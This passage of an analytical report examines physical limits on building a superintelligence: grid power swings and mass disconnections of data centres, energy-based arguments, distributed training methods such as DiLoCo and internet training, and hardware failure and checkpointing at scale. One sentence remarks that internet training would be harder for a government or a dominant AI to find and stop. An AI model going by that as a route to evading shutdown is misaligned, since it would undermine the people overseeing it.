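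Some utilities now limit how much a site's power demand can oscillate. Southern Company, which serves the south-eastern United States, sets the cap at 10 megawatts for frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz, and 2.5 megawatts between 5 and 55 hertz. In the 100,000-chip example, the main component of the swing has an amplitude of 24.9 megawatts. If the 10-megawatt cap refers to amplitude, a single job on about 40,000 H100s would reach it unless the owner smoothed the load.

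Splitting a training job among several sites makes the local swings in power demand smaller, but the grid as a whole still has to absorb the combined swing. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) points out that every site follows the same training clock, so their demand rises and falls together even if they connect to different substations.

The load can be smoothed, though. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that gives accelerators filler work when they would otherwise be idle. The filler draws up to 800 watts per chip, and in a test on a large training cluster it removed the training pulses completely. This wastes electricity. If H100s compute for 80% of each step, filling the gaps completely would raise their average power from 580 to 700 watts, about a fifth. *EasyRider* instead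 proposes putting energy storage in each rack's power supply, so that the power drawn from the grid changes only gradually. These swings therefore make a very large training run more expensive, but they give little reason to think it impossible.

### Data centres that disconnect together

Regulators are also worried about large loads that disconnect without warning. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure put a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. The grid's protection worked correctly, but the brief dip in voltage led data centres using 2,970 megawatts to switch to backup power. The sudden loss of demand pushed the voltage up, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, saw its total load fall from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. Its operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and the grid suffered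 no serious harm. Two earlier events in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, each involved about 1,500 megawatts.

The owners' equipment disconnects data centres from the grid. Battery systems take over when the voltage drops, and many of them count dips and switch to backup after, say, the third. Their behaviour is hard to predict from outside. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe a site that cut about a fifth of its load when the voltage fell to 72% of normal, but cut its entire load in a later event when the voltage fell only to 75%. In 160 documents, they found no computer model of a specific data centre that had correctly predicted its response to a new, measured disturbance.

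Regulators are developing rules for large computing sites that connect to the grid. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, issued its most serious type of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). The alert lists seven actions for grid companies, including tests before a new site starts up, but carries no penalties. In July the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards by the end of the year. PJM expects requirements for staying connected through voltage dips to follow in 2027. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to the regulator in November.

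For a superintelligence, these events matter mainly because sites in one region can lose grid power together. Backup systems may keep the chips running, but once a site switches to its generators, it typically can't return to the grid for 20 to 30 minutes. A system with all its computing in Northern Virginia would depend on backup power at many sites at once.

### Energy arguments against superintelligence

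The power needs of today's sites can make it seem that a superintelligence would need an impossible amount of energy. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, make this case with what they call the Erasi equation:

*E*(superintelligence) = *E*(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

The calculation uses 12 watts for *E*(brain), the power of a human brain, though the usual estimate is about 20. *f* is how much more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation, *G* is the number of people the system has to match, and *s* is how far it must surpass them. With *f* = 2.7 × 10¹³, *G* = 8 billion and *s* = 3, the system needs 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, trillions of times the generating capacity of the United States. Even with *G* = 1, it needs 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times that capacity.

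The estimate depends almost entirely on *f*, which comes from a simulation. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to reproduce brain tissue in biological detail, used 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity in 10 million neurons. Stiefel and Coggan scale this up to the 100 billion neurons they assume for a human brain, which gives 2.7 gigawatts, and then adjust for the simulation running slower than real time. Their inputs give an *f* of about 7 × 10¹², a quarter of the value they use, but even with this correction a single brain would need roughly 200 times US capacity.

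The serious problem is that the energy needed to simulate a machine is a poor guide to the energy needed to do its job another way. A person working out a multiplication by hand might take ten seconds, during which the brain uses 200 joules. A chip uses about 10⁻¹³ joules for the same multiplication. Applied in reverse, the comparison would make the chip two thousand trillion times more efficient than the brain.

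Stiefel and Coggan anticipate part of this objection. They accept that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, and that leaving out biological detail might save a factor of a thousand. But they insist that equal intelligence requires equal computation, including the work that molecules do inside each neuron. Nobody has shown that thinking needs all of that work, and the performance of existing AI suggests otherwise. Epoch reports that one chatbot query uses less energy than the roughly 10,000 joules a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. If *f* were 2.7 × 10¹³, 10,000 joules would power the equivalent of about 30 trillionths of a second of human thought. Stiefel and Coggan dismiss chatbots as recombining their training data, but a person could not produce even a mediocre paragraph in that time.

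A direct estimate gives a very different answer. Takahashi puts the brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations a second. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, a chip needs 1,000 watts to match that, or 50 times the brain's 20 watts. Davidson and colleagues estimate that chips can become about 200 times more energy-efficient within the current paradigm, which would reduce the 1,000 watts to 5. The table shows the results of the Erasi equation for these figures, again with *s* = 3.

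| Assumption | To surpass one brain | To surpass 8 billion brains |
|---|---|---|
| Stiefel and Coggan's *f* | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W | 7.8 × 10²⁴ W |
| Takahashi's brain estimate, present chips | 3 kW | 24,000 GW |
| Takahashi's brain estimate, chips 200 times better | 15 W | 120 GW |

For comparison, US generating capacity is about 1,200 gigawatts. The brain estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction, and calculations in a neuron may not correspond to FLOP at all. Chips also rarely reach their peak performance, and at 1% of peak the 3 kilowatts would become 300. But even if the figure in the second row were too low by a factor of a million, surpassing one brain would take 3 gigawatts, only slightly more than the largest planned site.

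Bostrom's definition does not require a superintelligence to match the combined computing of eight billion human brains, many of which are asleep or solving the same problems as others. If it did have to do three times the computing of everyone alive, then with present chips it would need more energy than the world now uses.

Training takes more energy than running a model, but supplying that energy is also feasible. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, and consider an AI training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, a hundred thousand times more. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, that run would need a gigawatt for about four months if the chips always ran at peak speed, and for perhaps ten months at realistic speeds.

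Efficiency is also improving. Epoch finds that the record for computing capacity at one site doubles every seven months, while the record for power doubles every ten, which implies that computing per watt at the largest sites doubles about every 23 months. At that pace, the industry would achieve the full 200-fold improvement in about 15 years. Davidson and colleagues think software could also become far better, perhaps by a factor of 10¹³. They call their work a rough research note, though, and the figure is largely a judgement about how much better than the brain an algorithm could be.

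AI has less room to grow by using more electricity. In early 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought AI's share of the world's electricity could rise about a hundredfold, from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30%. By mid-2026, Epoch put AI's demand at tens of gigawatts, roughly 1% of the world total, so part of that increase has already happened. Davidson and colleagues estimate that solar power on Earth could eventually expand the whole energy supply about 3,000 times, but that would require vast construction.

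Energy is therefore a weak argument against building a superintelligence, but it limits how much thinking the system can do at a time. By Takahashi's estimate, chips running on New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts could do as much arithmetic at full use as about a million human brains, or as much as ten thousand at 1% use.

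## Training one model, on one site and across several

A developer who can't get enough electricity in one place can split a training run among several sites, but the chips then have to keep exchanging results over long distances. Whether this works depends on how much they send and how often, which depends on how engineers divide the work.

### Four ways to divide the work

*Data parallelism* gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model and a different share of the batch. Each group calculates a *gradient*, a list of numbers, one per weight, that measure how a small change to each weight would affect the error. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same update. At each step, each group receives about two numbers per weight.

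*Tensor parallelism* divides each layer among several chips, which have to combine their partial results before they can start on the next layer.

*Pipeline parallelism* puts whole layers on different chips. Each chip passes its output to the next, and gradients travel back through the same chips. Little data crosses each boundary, but the last chip is idle until the first results reach it. Engineers therefore split the batch into smaller pieces that follow one another through the pipeline. With *p* stages and *m* pieces, each chip is idle for a share (*p* − 1)/(*p* − 1 + *m*) of the time. For eight stages, that is 47% with eight pieces and 11% with 56. Newer schedules can remove nearly all the waiting by filling the gaps with calculations that other chips do not yet depend on.

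*Expert parallelism* splits a mixture-of-experts model by putting different experts on different chips. At nearly every layer, the data for each token travels to the chip that holds the right expert.

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives formulas for the traffic that each method causes. The table applies them to a model with 100 layers and about 120 billion weights, trained on batches of 4 million tokens. Each method divides the work eight ways, and each number takes two bytes. The row for expert parallelism assumes a larger version of the model with eight experts in each layer.

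| Method | What the chips exchange | How often | Total traffic per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | layer outputs and their gradients | at each boundary between stages | 1.4 terabytes |
| Data | gradients for all weights | once per step | 3.4 terabytes |
| Expert | layer outputs and their gradients | at nearly every layer | 17 terabytes |
| Tensor | partial results | within every layer | 275 terabytes |

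Tensor parallelism causes about 80 times as much traffic as data parallelism here, and the chips have to wait for that traffic in every layer. Engineers therefore use tensor parallelism among chips with very fast links, usually in the same rack. Data parallelism suits long distances best because it needs only one exchange per step.

A large cluster does best with a mixture of data, pipeline and tensor parallelism. Data and pipeline traffic grow in proportion to the number of parts the work is split into, but tensor traffic grows only with the square root of that number once it is large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that if network traffic were the only consideration, a cluster with 16 times as many chips should have four times as much tensor parallelism and twice as much of each of the other two.

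### Critical batch size

Data parallelism can spread a step over more chips only if the batch is large enough to share out. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the change that would reduce the error on all the training data. A larger batch makes the estimate less noisy, but once it is accurate, further examples add little. Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed a formula for this in 2018:

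progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + *b*₀/*b*)

Here *b* is the batch size and *b*₀ is the *critical batch size*. When *b* is far below *b*₀, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step, so twice as many chips can finish the run in about half as many steps. At the critical size, each step makes half of the maximum progress. At ten times the critical size, each step uses ten times the computation but makes only 1.8 times the progress, or 91% of the maximum.

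The critical batch size therefore determines roughly how many steps a run must do in sequence. It rises during training as the model's error falls, so better models can use larger batches. Nobody knows how quickly it rises in the largest runs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume in their main scenario that it grows as the sixth root of a run's total computation, so a run with a million times more computation could use batches only ten times larger. Measurements by the Chinese company DeepSeek suggest something close to the cube root, which would allow batches about 90 times larger.

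### Where efficiency starts to fall

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use these relationships to estimate the largest training run a cluster could complete in three months. They assume that a model needs 20 tokens of training data per weight, a ratio from an earlier study of how to get the best model for a given amount of computation. A run with a hundred times the computation then has ten times the weights and ten times the data. Unless batches also become ten times larger, the run needs more steps in the same three months, so each step has to finish sooner.

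The cluster's owner can shorten a training step only by dividing it among more chips, which gives each chip a smaller piece of work. An H100 calculates much faster than it reads its memory, so it runs at full speed only when it multiplies blocks of at least about 900 by 900 numbers. On smaller blocks it spends more time waiting, first for its own memory and then for other chips.

With H100s and 2024 network links, training runs larger than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP fall below 80% of the efficiency a single chip can sustain. For mixture-of-experts models, the threshold is 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Larger runs are still possible, but each added chip contributes less. The table shows how far the threshold for ordinary models would move with better hardware.

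| Hardware | Efficiency falls above |
|---|---|
| H100s with 2024 links | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| All chips linked at the speed now found within a server | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

Either improvement alone helps by a factor of 5 to 20, while the two together help by a factor of 2,500. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think the combination may be unrealistic, because after a tenfold cut in delay, sending a message to another chip would take only a few times as long as a chip takes to access its own memory.

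### The latency wall

A company can buy more bandwidth, but it can't buy its way past operations that have to happen in order. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified model, each layer needs two multiplications on the way forward and two more on the way back. They allow 9 microseconds for each one. About half of that is the shortest time in which they could get an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, to complete any multiplication, and the rest allows for the network. For a model with 100 layers:

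shortest step = 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds

Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run can have at most 2.2 billion steps. With 4 million tokens per batch, it can process 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model with 430 trillion weights. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP in total. Under these assumptions, a larger run could not finish in time, however many chips it used. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call this limit the *latency wall*.

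Erdil and Schneider-Joseph regard their estimate of the wall as uncertain by one or two orders of magnitude, because it depends on the square of each input. The dependence is squared because a larger run needs both more weights and more data. Doubling the batch size would raise the limit fourfold, and so would halving the number of layers, halving the delay or training for six months instead of three. In a scenario they consider rather optimistic, batches can grow as quickly as DeepSeek's measurements suggest. The wall then moves to about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and the threshold at which efficiency falls moves to about 3 × 10³³. A run at the new wall would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

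They also assume that chips never fail and that mixture-of-experts models use every expert equally, which makes large runs look easier than they are. They consider only models built and trained in roughly the current way, but a new training method could need far fewer sequential steps.

Training for longer is the simplest way to get more steps. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in the size of training runs since 2018 to longer training times. Training times can't keep growing for long, because a project that starts a year later with better chips and algorithms may finish first.

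Cost will probably limit training runs before the wall does. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars, and the wall is at twenty times that much compute.

Splitting every layer between distant sites is as impractical for training as for inference. With 1,000 kilometres of fibre between the sites, the 400 operations in a step would take at least two seconds. The largest possible three-month run would then be about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than developers already use.

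### The largest runs in late 2026

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run with a public estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Epoch finds that the computation used in leading runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would reach the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP threshold a little over two years after Grok 4 and the latency wall six or seven years after it.

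Companies now publish little about the size of their training runs, so larger ones may exist, but one recent disclosure is evidence against this. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the state of the art, had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many had taken far less. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), noted that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have used more, and guessed that the model it plans to start training in January 2027 will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

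No known training run is yet too large for a single site. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* named Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity. Epoch AI had projected that it would have the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s by July. Running at 30% of peak speed, that many chips could do about 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, five times the estimate for Grok 4. A developer might still spread a run over several sites because other work occupies part of each one.

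### A design for ten gigawatts

Larger training runs may have to be spread across several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run, which would use several times the power of any site in operation. Data centres would be built next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Together they would hold about 3.7 million accelerators. Running at 30% of peak speed for 100 days, they could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

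Epoch's example is a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion weights, 4 trillion of them active for each token, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. Each site holds at least one complete copy of the model, and the sites use data parallelism between them. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, the run has about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Epoch wants the gradient exchange in each step to take no more than 250 milliseconds, so that it lengthens the run by at most 5% even if the chips sit idle during the exchange.

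Exchanging the gradients takes about 220 milliseconds in total. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and the switches add almost nothing. At two bytes per weight, the gradients come to 144 terabytes, which take about 190 milliseconds to send over a link of 6 petabits (6,000 trillion bits) per second.

No single existing cable comes close to this bandwidth. MAREA, a large cable under the Atlantic, carries 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth as much. But the network would be cheap compared with the rest of the project. Epoch estimates $290 million for the cables and their installation and $120 million for the switches. The total of $410 million is less than half a percent of the roughly $90 billion the buildings would cost. The computing hardware would cost another $150 billion.

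The batch size is the weakest part of the design. Epoch extrapolates its 1.1 billion tokens from published experiments, and that is 17 times the largest batch DeepSeek used for V3. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main formula gives only about 130 million tokens for a run and model like this. With batches that small, the run would need 15 million steps of 0.57 seconds each, and the exchange could add 39% to the training time instead of 5%. Tripling the bandwidth would reduce that to about 15%, and at Epoch's prices the network would still cost about $700 million. So if Epoch is wrong about the batch size, the run would be slower and the network more expensive, but the plan would still work.

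Developers have already tried smaller versions of this. According to Epoch, Google used data parallelism to split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data centre buildings, and NVIDIA tested a similar method on a model with 340 billion weights in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft has said it wants to train models across widely separated regions. The NVIDIA test is the most relevant to training over long distances, but two sites are much easier to coordinate than 23.

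Epoch expects companies to prefer one large campus as long as they can get the power. A single site is simpler to run, needs no permits for fibre across many states, and works with any training method, including future ones that need far more communication. Epoch thinks that above 10 gigawatts, companies will turn to networks of sites, each with a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

Bandwidth between continents would limit such a network much more than distance. A loop of fibre around the Earth would have a delay of about 200 milliseconds, 4% of Epoch's 4.8-second step, but sending one set of gradients for the 72-trillion-weight model through the MAREA cable would take almost six seconds. A developer who wanted sites on both sides of the Atlantic would have to lay many more cables or exchange data less often.

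### DiLoCo

A method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, takes the second option. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, introduced it in 2023. Each site starts with the same weights and trains on its own share of the data for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far their weights have moved:

average change = average over all sites of (weights at the last exchange − weights now)

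The system uses this average as it would an ordinary gradient to update the shared weights, which every site then adopts. Each update also carries over part of the previous ones, a technique known as momentum. The researchers found that this gave a much better model than averaging the sites' weights.

If the sites take 500 steps between exchanges, they send about a five-hundredth as much data. In Epoch's 10-gigawatt example, 500 steps would last 40 minutes, so a six-second transfer through MAREA would add little to the training time. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges one fragment at a time while training continues. This spreads out the traffic, so the network needs less peak capacity.

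The saving has a drawback, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and some of their work is wasted. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) draws on experiments by Zachary Charles and colleagues in which going from one site to eight had roughly the same effect as losing a third of the computation.

If the loss keeps growing at that rate, a run over 23 sites would need about 1.8 times as much computation as a centralised run to get the same result, and a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much. A company that can afford the $410 million network would therefore do better to exchange gradients at every step than to spend almost twice as much on computing.

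### Decoupled DiLoCo

In the original DiLoCo, every site has to wait for the slowest one at each exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its system has several groups of chips, called learners, and a central synchroniser that runs on ordinary processors. The learners train continuously, without waiting for one another. The synchroniser collects one fragment of the weights at a time from whichever learners are ready, merges the copies, giving more influence to learners that have processed more data, and sends back the result. It can proceed with only one learner, but it waits briefly for others if there is time to spare.

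*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind also tested the system over real distances, training a model with 12 billion weights across four separate regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At two bytes per weight, sending the whole model over such a link takes between 38 and 96 seconds, so an exchange at every step would have left the chips idle most of the time. The run was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronisation.

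The researchers also simulated very unreliable hardware, a cluster of 1.2 million chips in which each chip fails about once a year, so that one fails somewhere every 26 seconds. A conventional system that drops broken parts and continues without them spent 58% of its time on useful work. A system with eight learners spent 88%, because a failure stops only the learner in which it happens.

To see how such failures affect the finished model, the researchers used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens while simulating failures. It scored 69.8 on a set of text tests and 58.6 on a set of image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for a conventional baseline trained without failures. After further training as an assistant, it did worse than the baseline on a test of knowledge (18.3 against 21.4) and better on one of mathematics (28.7 against 23.8). Differences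 of this size in both directions suggest noise more than a consistent loss.

These results are encouraging, but they come from small models. The 5-billion-weight run took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 1/17,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. The experiments used about a thousand real chips, and the millions of chips were simulated. Douillard and colleagues report that quality matched conventional training for models of up to 9 billion weights, and that the method compares better as models grow. If that trend continues, Epoch's estimate of the loss is too pessimistic for large models, but nobody has published a test near the scale of a leading run.

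The method has other uses that may matter sooner. Learners can use different generations of chips, so an owner can add old hardware to a new run. They can also join or leave during a run. In one experiment, the researchers raised the number of learners from 4 to 16 for part of a run to simulate spare chips becoming available at night. The run finished in 62% of the original time, whereas conventional training with the same extra chips took 80%.

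### Training over the internet

If a training run can work over slow links, it might not need data centres. Several small companies, including Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research, train models over the ordinary internet on computers owned by many different people. But a home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, and Epoch calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 at that speed with standard data parallelism would take 5,000 years.

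These projects combine DiLoCo with compression. They round each number in the exchange to 8 or even 4 bits instead of 32, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, for about 38 minutes at a time, then took 7 minutes to exchange updates. Pluralis instead splits the model's layers among participants, so no participant needs enough memory for the whole model.

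In December 2025, Epoch estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used in the leading centralised runs. The compute used in internet runs was growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for the leading centralised runs. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts that they will hold, because the main constraint is the number of chips that volunteers or paid participants will contribute. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A network with hardware worth as much as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could complete a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. However, Bitcoin pays its participants directly, and a training run would need some other way to reward them.

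McCandlish's disclosure makes the gap look smaller. Folding@home could have supplied 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the 10²⁶ ceiling he gave for most of the year's Claude models. But spreading a run over 10,000 participants might waste five-sixths of the work, leaving the equivalent of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Participants would also need Anthropic's data and methods, which may be harder to obtain than chips. Internet training is therefore unlikely to produce the first superintelligence. It could still help others build one later, and it would be harder for a government or a dominant AI to find and stop than a run in a few large buildings.

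*Reinforcement learning* is much easier to spread out than other parts of modern training. In this stage, a model that has already learned to predict text attempts many problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. Copies of the model can make these attempts anywhere, using weights a few steps out of date, and send back only the text they produce. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. The machines that made the attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated the weights. As developers move more of their computation to this stage, a larger share of each run can take place far from the main site.

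### How much has to be in one place

A model can be trained across several sites, but in a data-parallel run each site needs enough memory for a complete copy of it. For Epoch's 72-trillion-weight example, the weights, their gradients and the running averages that the training procedure keeps take up about 16 bytes per weight, or 1.2 petabytes in total. An NVL72 rack has about 13 terabytes of accelerator memory, so 90 racks could hold everything. At 120 kilowatts each, they would use about 11 megawatts. A real site would need more memory for intermediate results, but even several times as many racks would be a small fraction of the smallest site in Epoch's design.

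The power available at any one site therefore does not limit the size of a single model. The case is strongest for a few large sites with dedicated fibre, because NVIDIA has tested that arrangement with two sites and the rest of the argument follows from known costs and delays. It is weaker for distant sites with slow links, where the method works well on small models but has not been tested on a large one.

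Training across many sites still produces a single model, not one per site. If the sites exchange updates at every step, all the copies have the same weights throughout training. With DiLoCo, the copies differ slightly between exchanges, but training still ends with one set of weights.

Training across several sites makes the owner depend on more equipment in more places. In Epoch's design, every training step needs gradients from all 23 sites, so a power cut at one site or a severed fibre cable would stop the other 22 until engineers worked around the fault.

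## Hardware failure in very large machines

A training run that needs every chip at every step stops whenever one of them fails, so each chip an owner adds makes stops more frequent. Suppose that a chip, together with its share of the server and network around it, runs for an average time *m* before something breaks. If failures are independent and equally likely at any moment, one chip has a chance of e^(−*t*/*m*) of surviving for a time *t*. The chance that all *N* chips survive is e^(−*Nt*/*m*), the same as for a single part with an average life of *m*/*N*:

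time between failures = *m* / *N*

According to *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for large clusters, a job on 100,000 GPUs will probably fail within half an hour if each link between a server and the network lasts five years on average. Five years divided by 100,000 is 26 minutes.

### The failure record

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days in which Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 GPUs. The run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of the stops, mostly for maintenance. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of them. The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Software handled nearly all the failures, and engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times.

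At that rate, *m* is about 50,700 hours, or 5.8 years, per chip. One of the 3.7 million accelerators in Epoch's 10-gigawatt design would therefore fail about every 49 seconds.

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) tested the formula on 11 months of records from two Meta clusters with 24,000 GPUs between them. For jobs on more than about 32 GPUs, the time between failures shrank roughly in proportion to the number of GPUs. The larger cluster had 6.5 failures a day per 1,000 eight-GPU servers. From this rate, the paper projects a failure every 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes for one on 131,072. These projections fit badly with the paper's own measurement of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, which would imply a failure every half hour at 16,384.

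Failure rates also vary a great deal over time. In the larger cluster, the rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day. A few bad servers caused many of the failures. Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 servers that failed repeatedly but passed the usual checks, and removing them cut the failure rate of large jobs from 14% to 4%.

The Llama 3 training run had 3.8 unexpected stops a day per 1,000 servers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 on the same measure for a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, so parts seem to have become more reliable. But the paper gives a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. At the 32,000-GPU job's rate per server, a machine that size would fail every 50 minutes, so the larger number of GPUs doesn't fully explain the 18-minute figure.

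Other companies report similar results. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs that was productive up to 97% of the time. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPUs, and hardware faults interrupted the run several times an hour, according to its report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

| Job | Chips | Time between interruptions | Time spent on useful work |
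|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 9,600 | – | up to 97% |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | over 90% |
| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 | 30 minutes or less | 93% |
| Meta's calculation for a job that restarts as a whole | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |

The companies define useful work differently. Google's 93%, for instance, includes steps that the run had to repeat, about 4.5% of the total. But the first four rows show that engineers have so far coped with failures on clusters of tens of thousands of chips.

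A part can also slow a job down without failing. Meta found that a single slow GPU could delay thousands of others, because every chip waits for the slowest one. *MCCL* cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average.

### How often to save

After a failure, a run resumes from its last *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the weights and everything else it needs to continue. Saving often takes up time, but saving rarely means that each failure destroys more work. Suppose that a save takes *C* seconds, that the run computes for *T* seconds between saves, and that failures come every *μ* seconds on average. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) gives the share of time lost as roughly

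loss = *C*/*T* + *T*/(2*μ*)

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost to failures, which on average strike halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, and this gives the Young–Daly rule:

*T* = √(2*Cμ*)

*Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) recounts that Young proposed a rule for how often a machine should save its work, and that Daly later refined it to account for recovery time. At the best interval, the machine loses a fraction √(2*C*/*μ*) of its time, where *C* is the time each save takes and *μ* is the average time between failures. Because *μ* is inversely proportional to the number of chips, the loss grows with the square root of that number. An owner who makes the cluster a hundred times larger can keep the loss the same by making saves a hundred times faster.

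At the Llama 3 rate, a million chips would suffer a failure about every three minutes. If a save took 30 seconds, the rule would set the interval between saves at 105 seconds, and the formula above would give a loss of 57%. But *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) describes the rule as an approximation that is valid only when saves are short compared with the time between failures. The exact calculation used in the table, which assumes that failures happen at random moments, gives a loss of 47%, or about half the cluster's time. With a one-second save, the loss would be about a tenth.

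| Chips | Time between failures | Loss with 30-second saves | Loss with one-second saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 7% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 17% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 47% | 10% |

These figures leave out the time it takes to restart.

Saves have become much faster. Kokolis and colleagues assumed that a save takes five minutes, which would be longer than the average time between failures at a million chips. ByteDance's newer system keeps backups on other machines in the cluster, placed so that one fault is unlikely to destroy both the original and the backup. It can save at every training step using less than 0.9% of the running time, so a failure loses little more than one step of work. If this still works at a million chips, saving will not be the main problem.

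### Restarting

Restarting is harder to speed up, because some of the work grows with the cluster. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Finding replacement machines could take another five minutes unless spares were ready. The first training step after a restart took several minutes, compared with a normal 20 seconds. In all, a restart at 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a restart that long leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

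If a million chips all had to restart whenever one failed, they would make almost no progress in training. With restarts that took 10 minutes and failures every three minutes on average, only about one restart in 27 would finish before the next failure.

Meta's solution is to restart only the part of the cluster that failed. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, engineers divided the cluster into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model, and shut one of them down. The other 11 stalled for about three minutes and then continued training. When the twelfth group returned, it took the current weights from the others and contributed a gradient of zero for one step, so that all 12 finished that step in the same state. Its return delayed training by another 100 seconds. Salpekar and colleagues expect fixes to halve the initial three-minute stall, which would bring the total delay to around three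 minutes per failure. They calculate that the cluster would then train for 80% of the time instead of 44%. In smaller experiments on 256 GPUs, losing groups caused fluctuations during training but no lasting harm to the model.

Even this would fail at a million chips, because a three-minute stall after each failure would leave no time for training before the next one. Google's system for Gemini 2.5 loses only tens of seconds per interruption, then continues at about 97% of full speed while the broken section recovers. If it lost 30 seconds each time at a million chips, the stalls would take up a sixth of the run. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the healthy groups would keep training throughout.

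### Chips that compute wrongly

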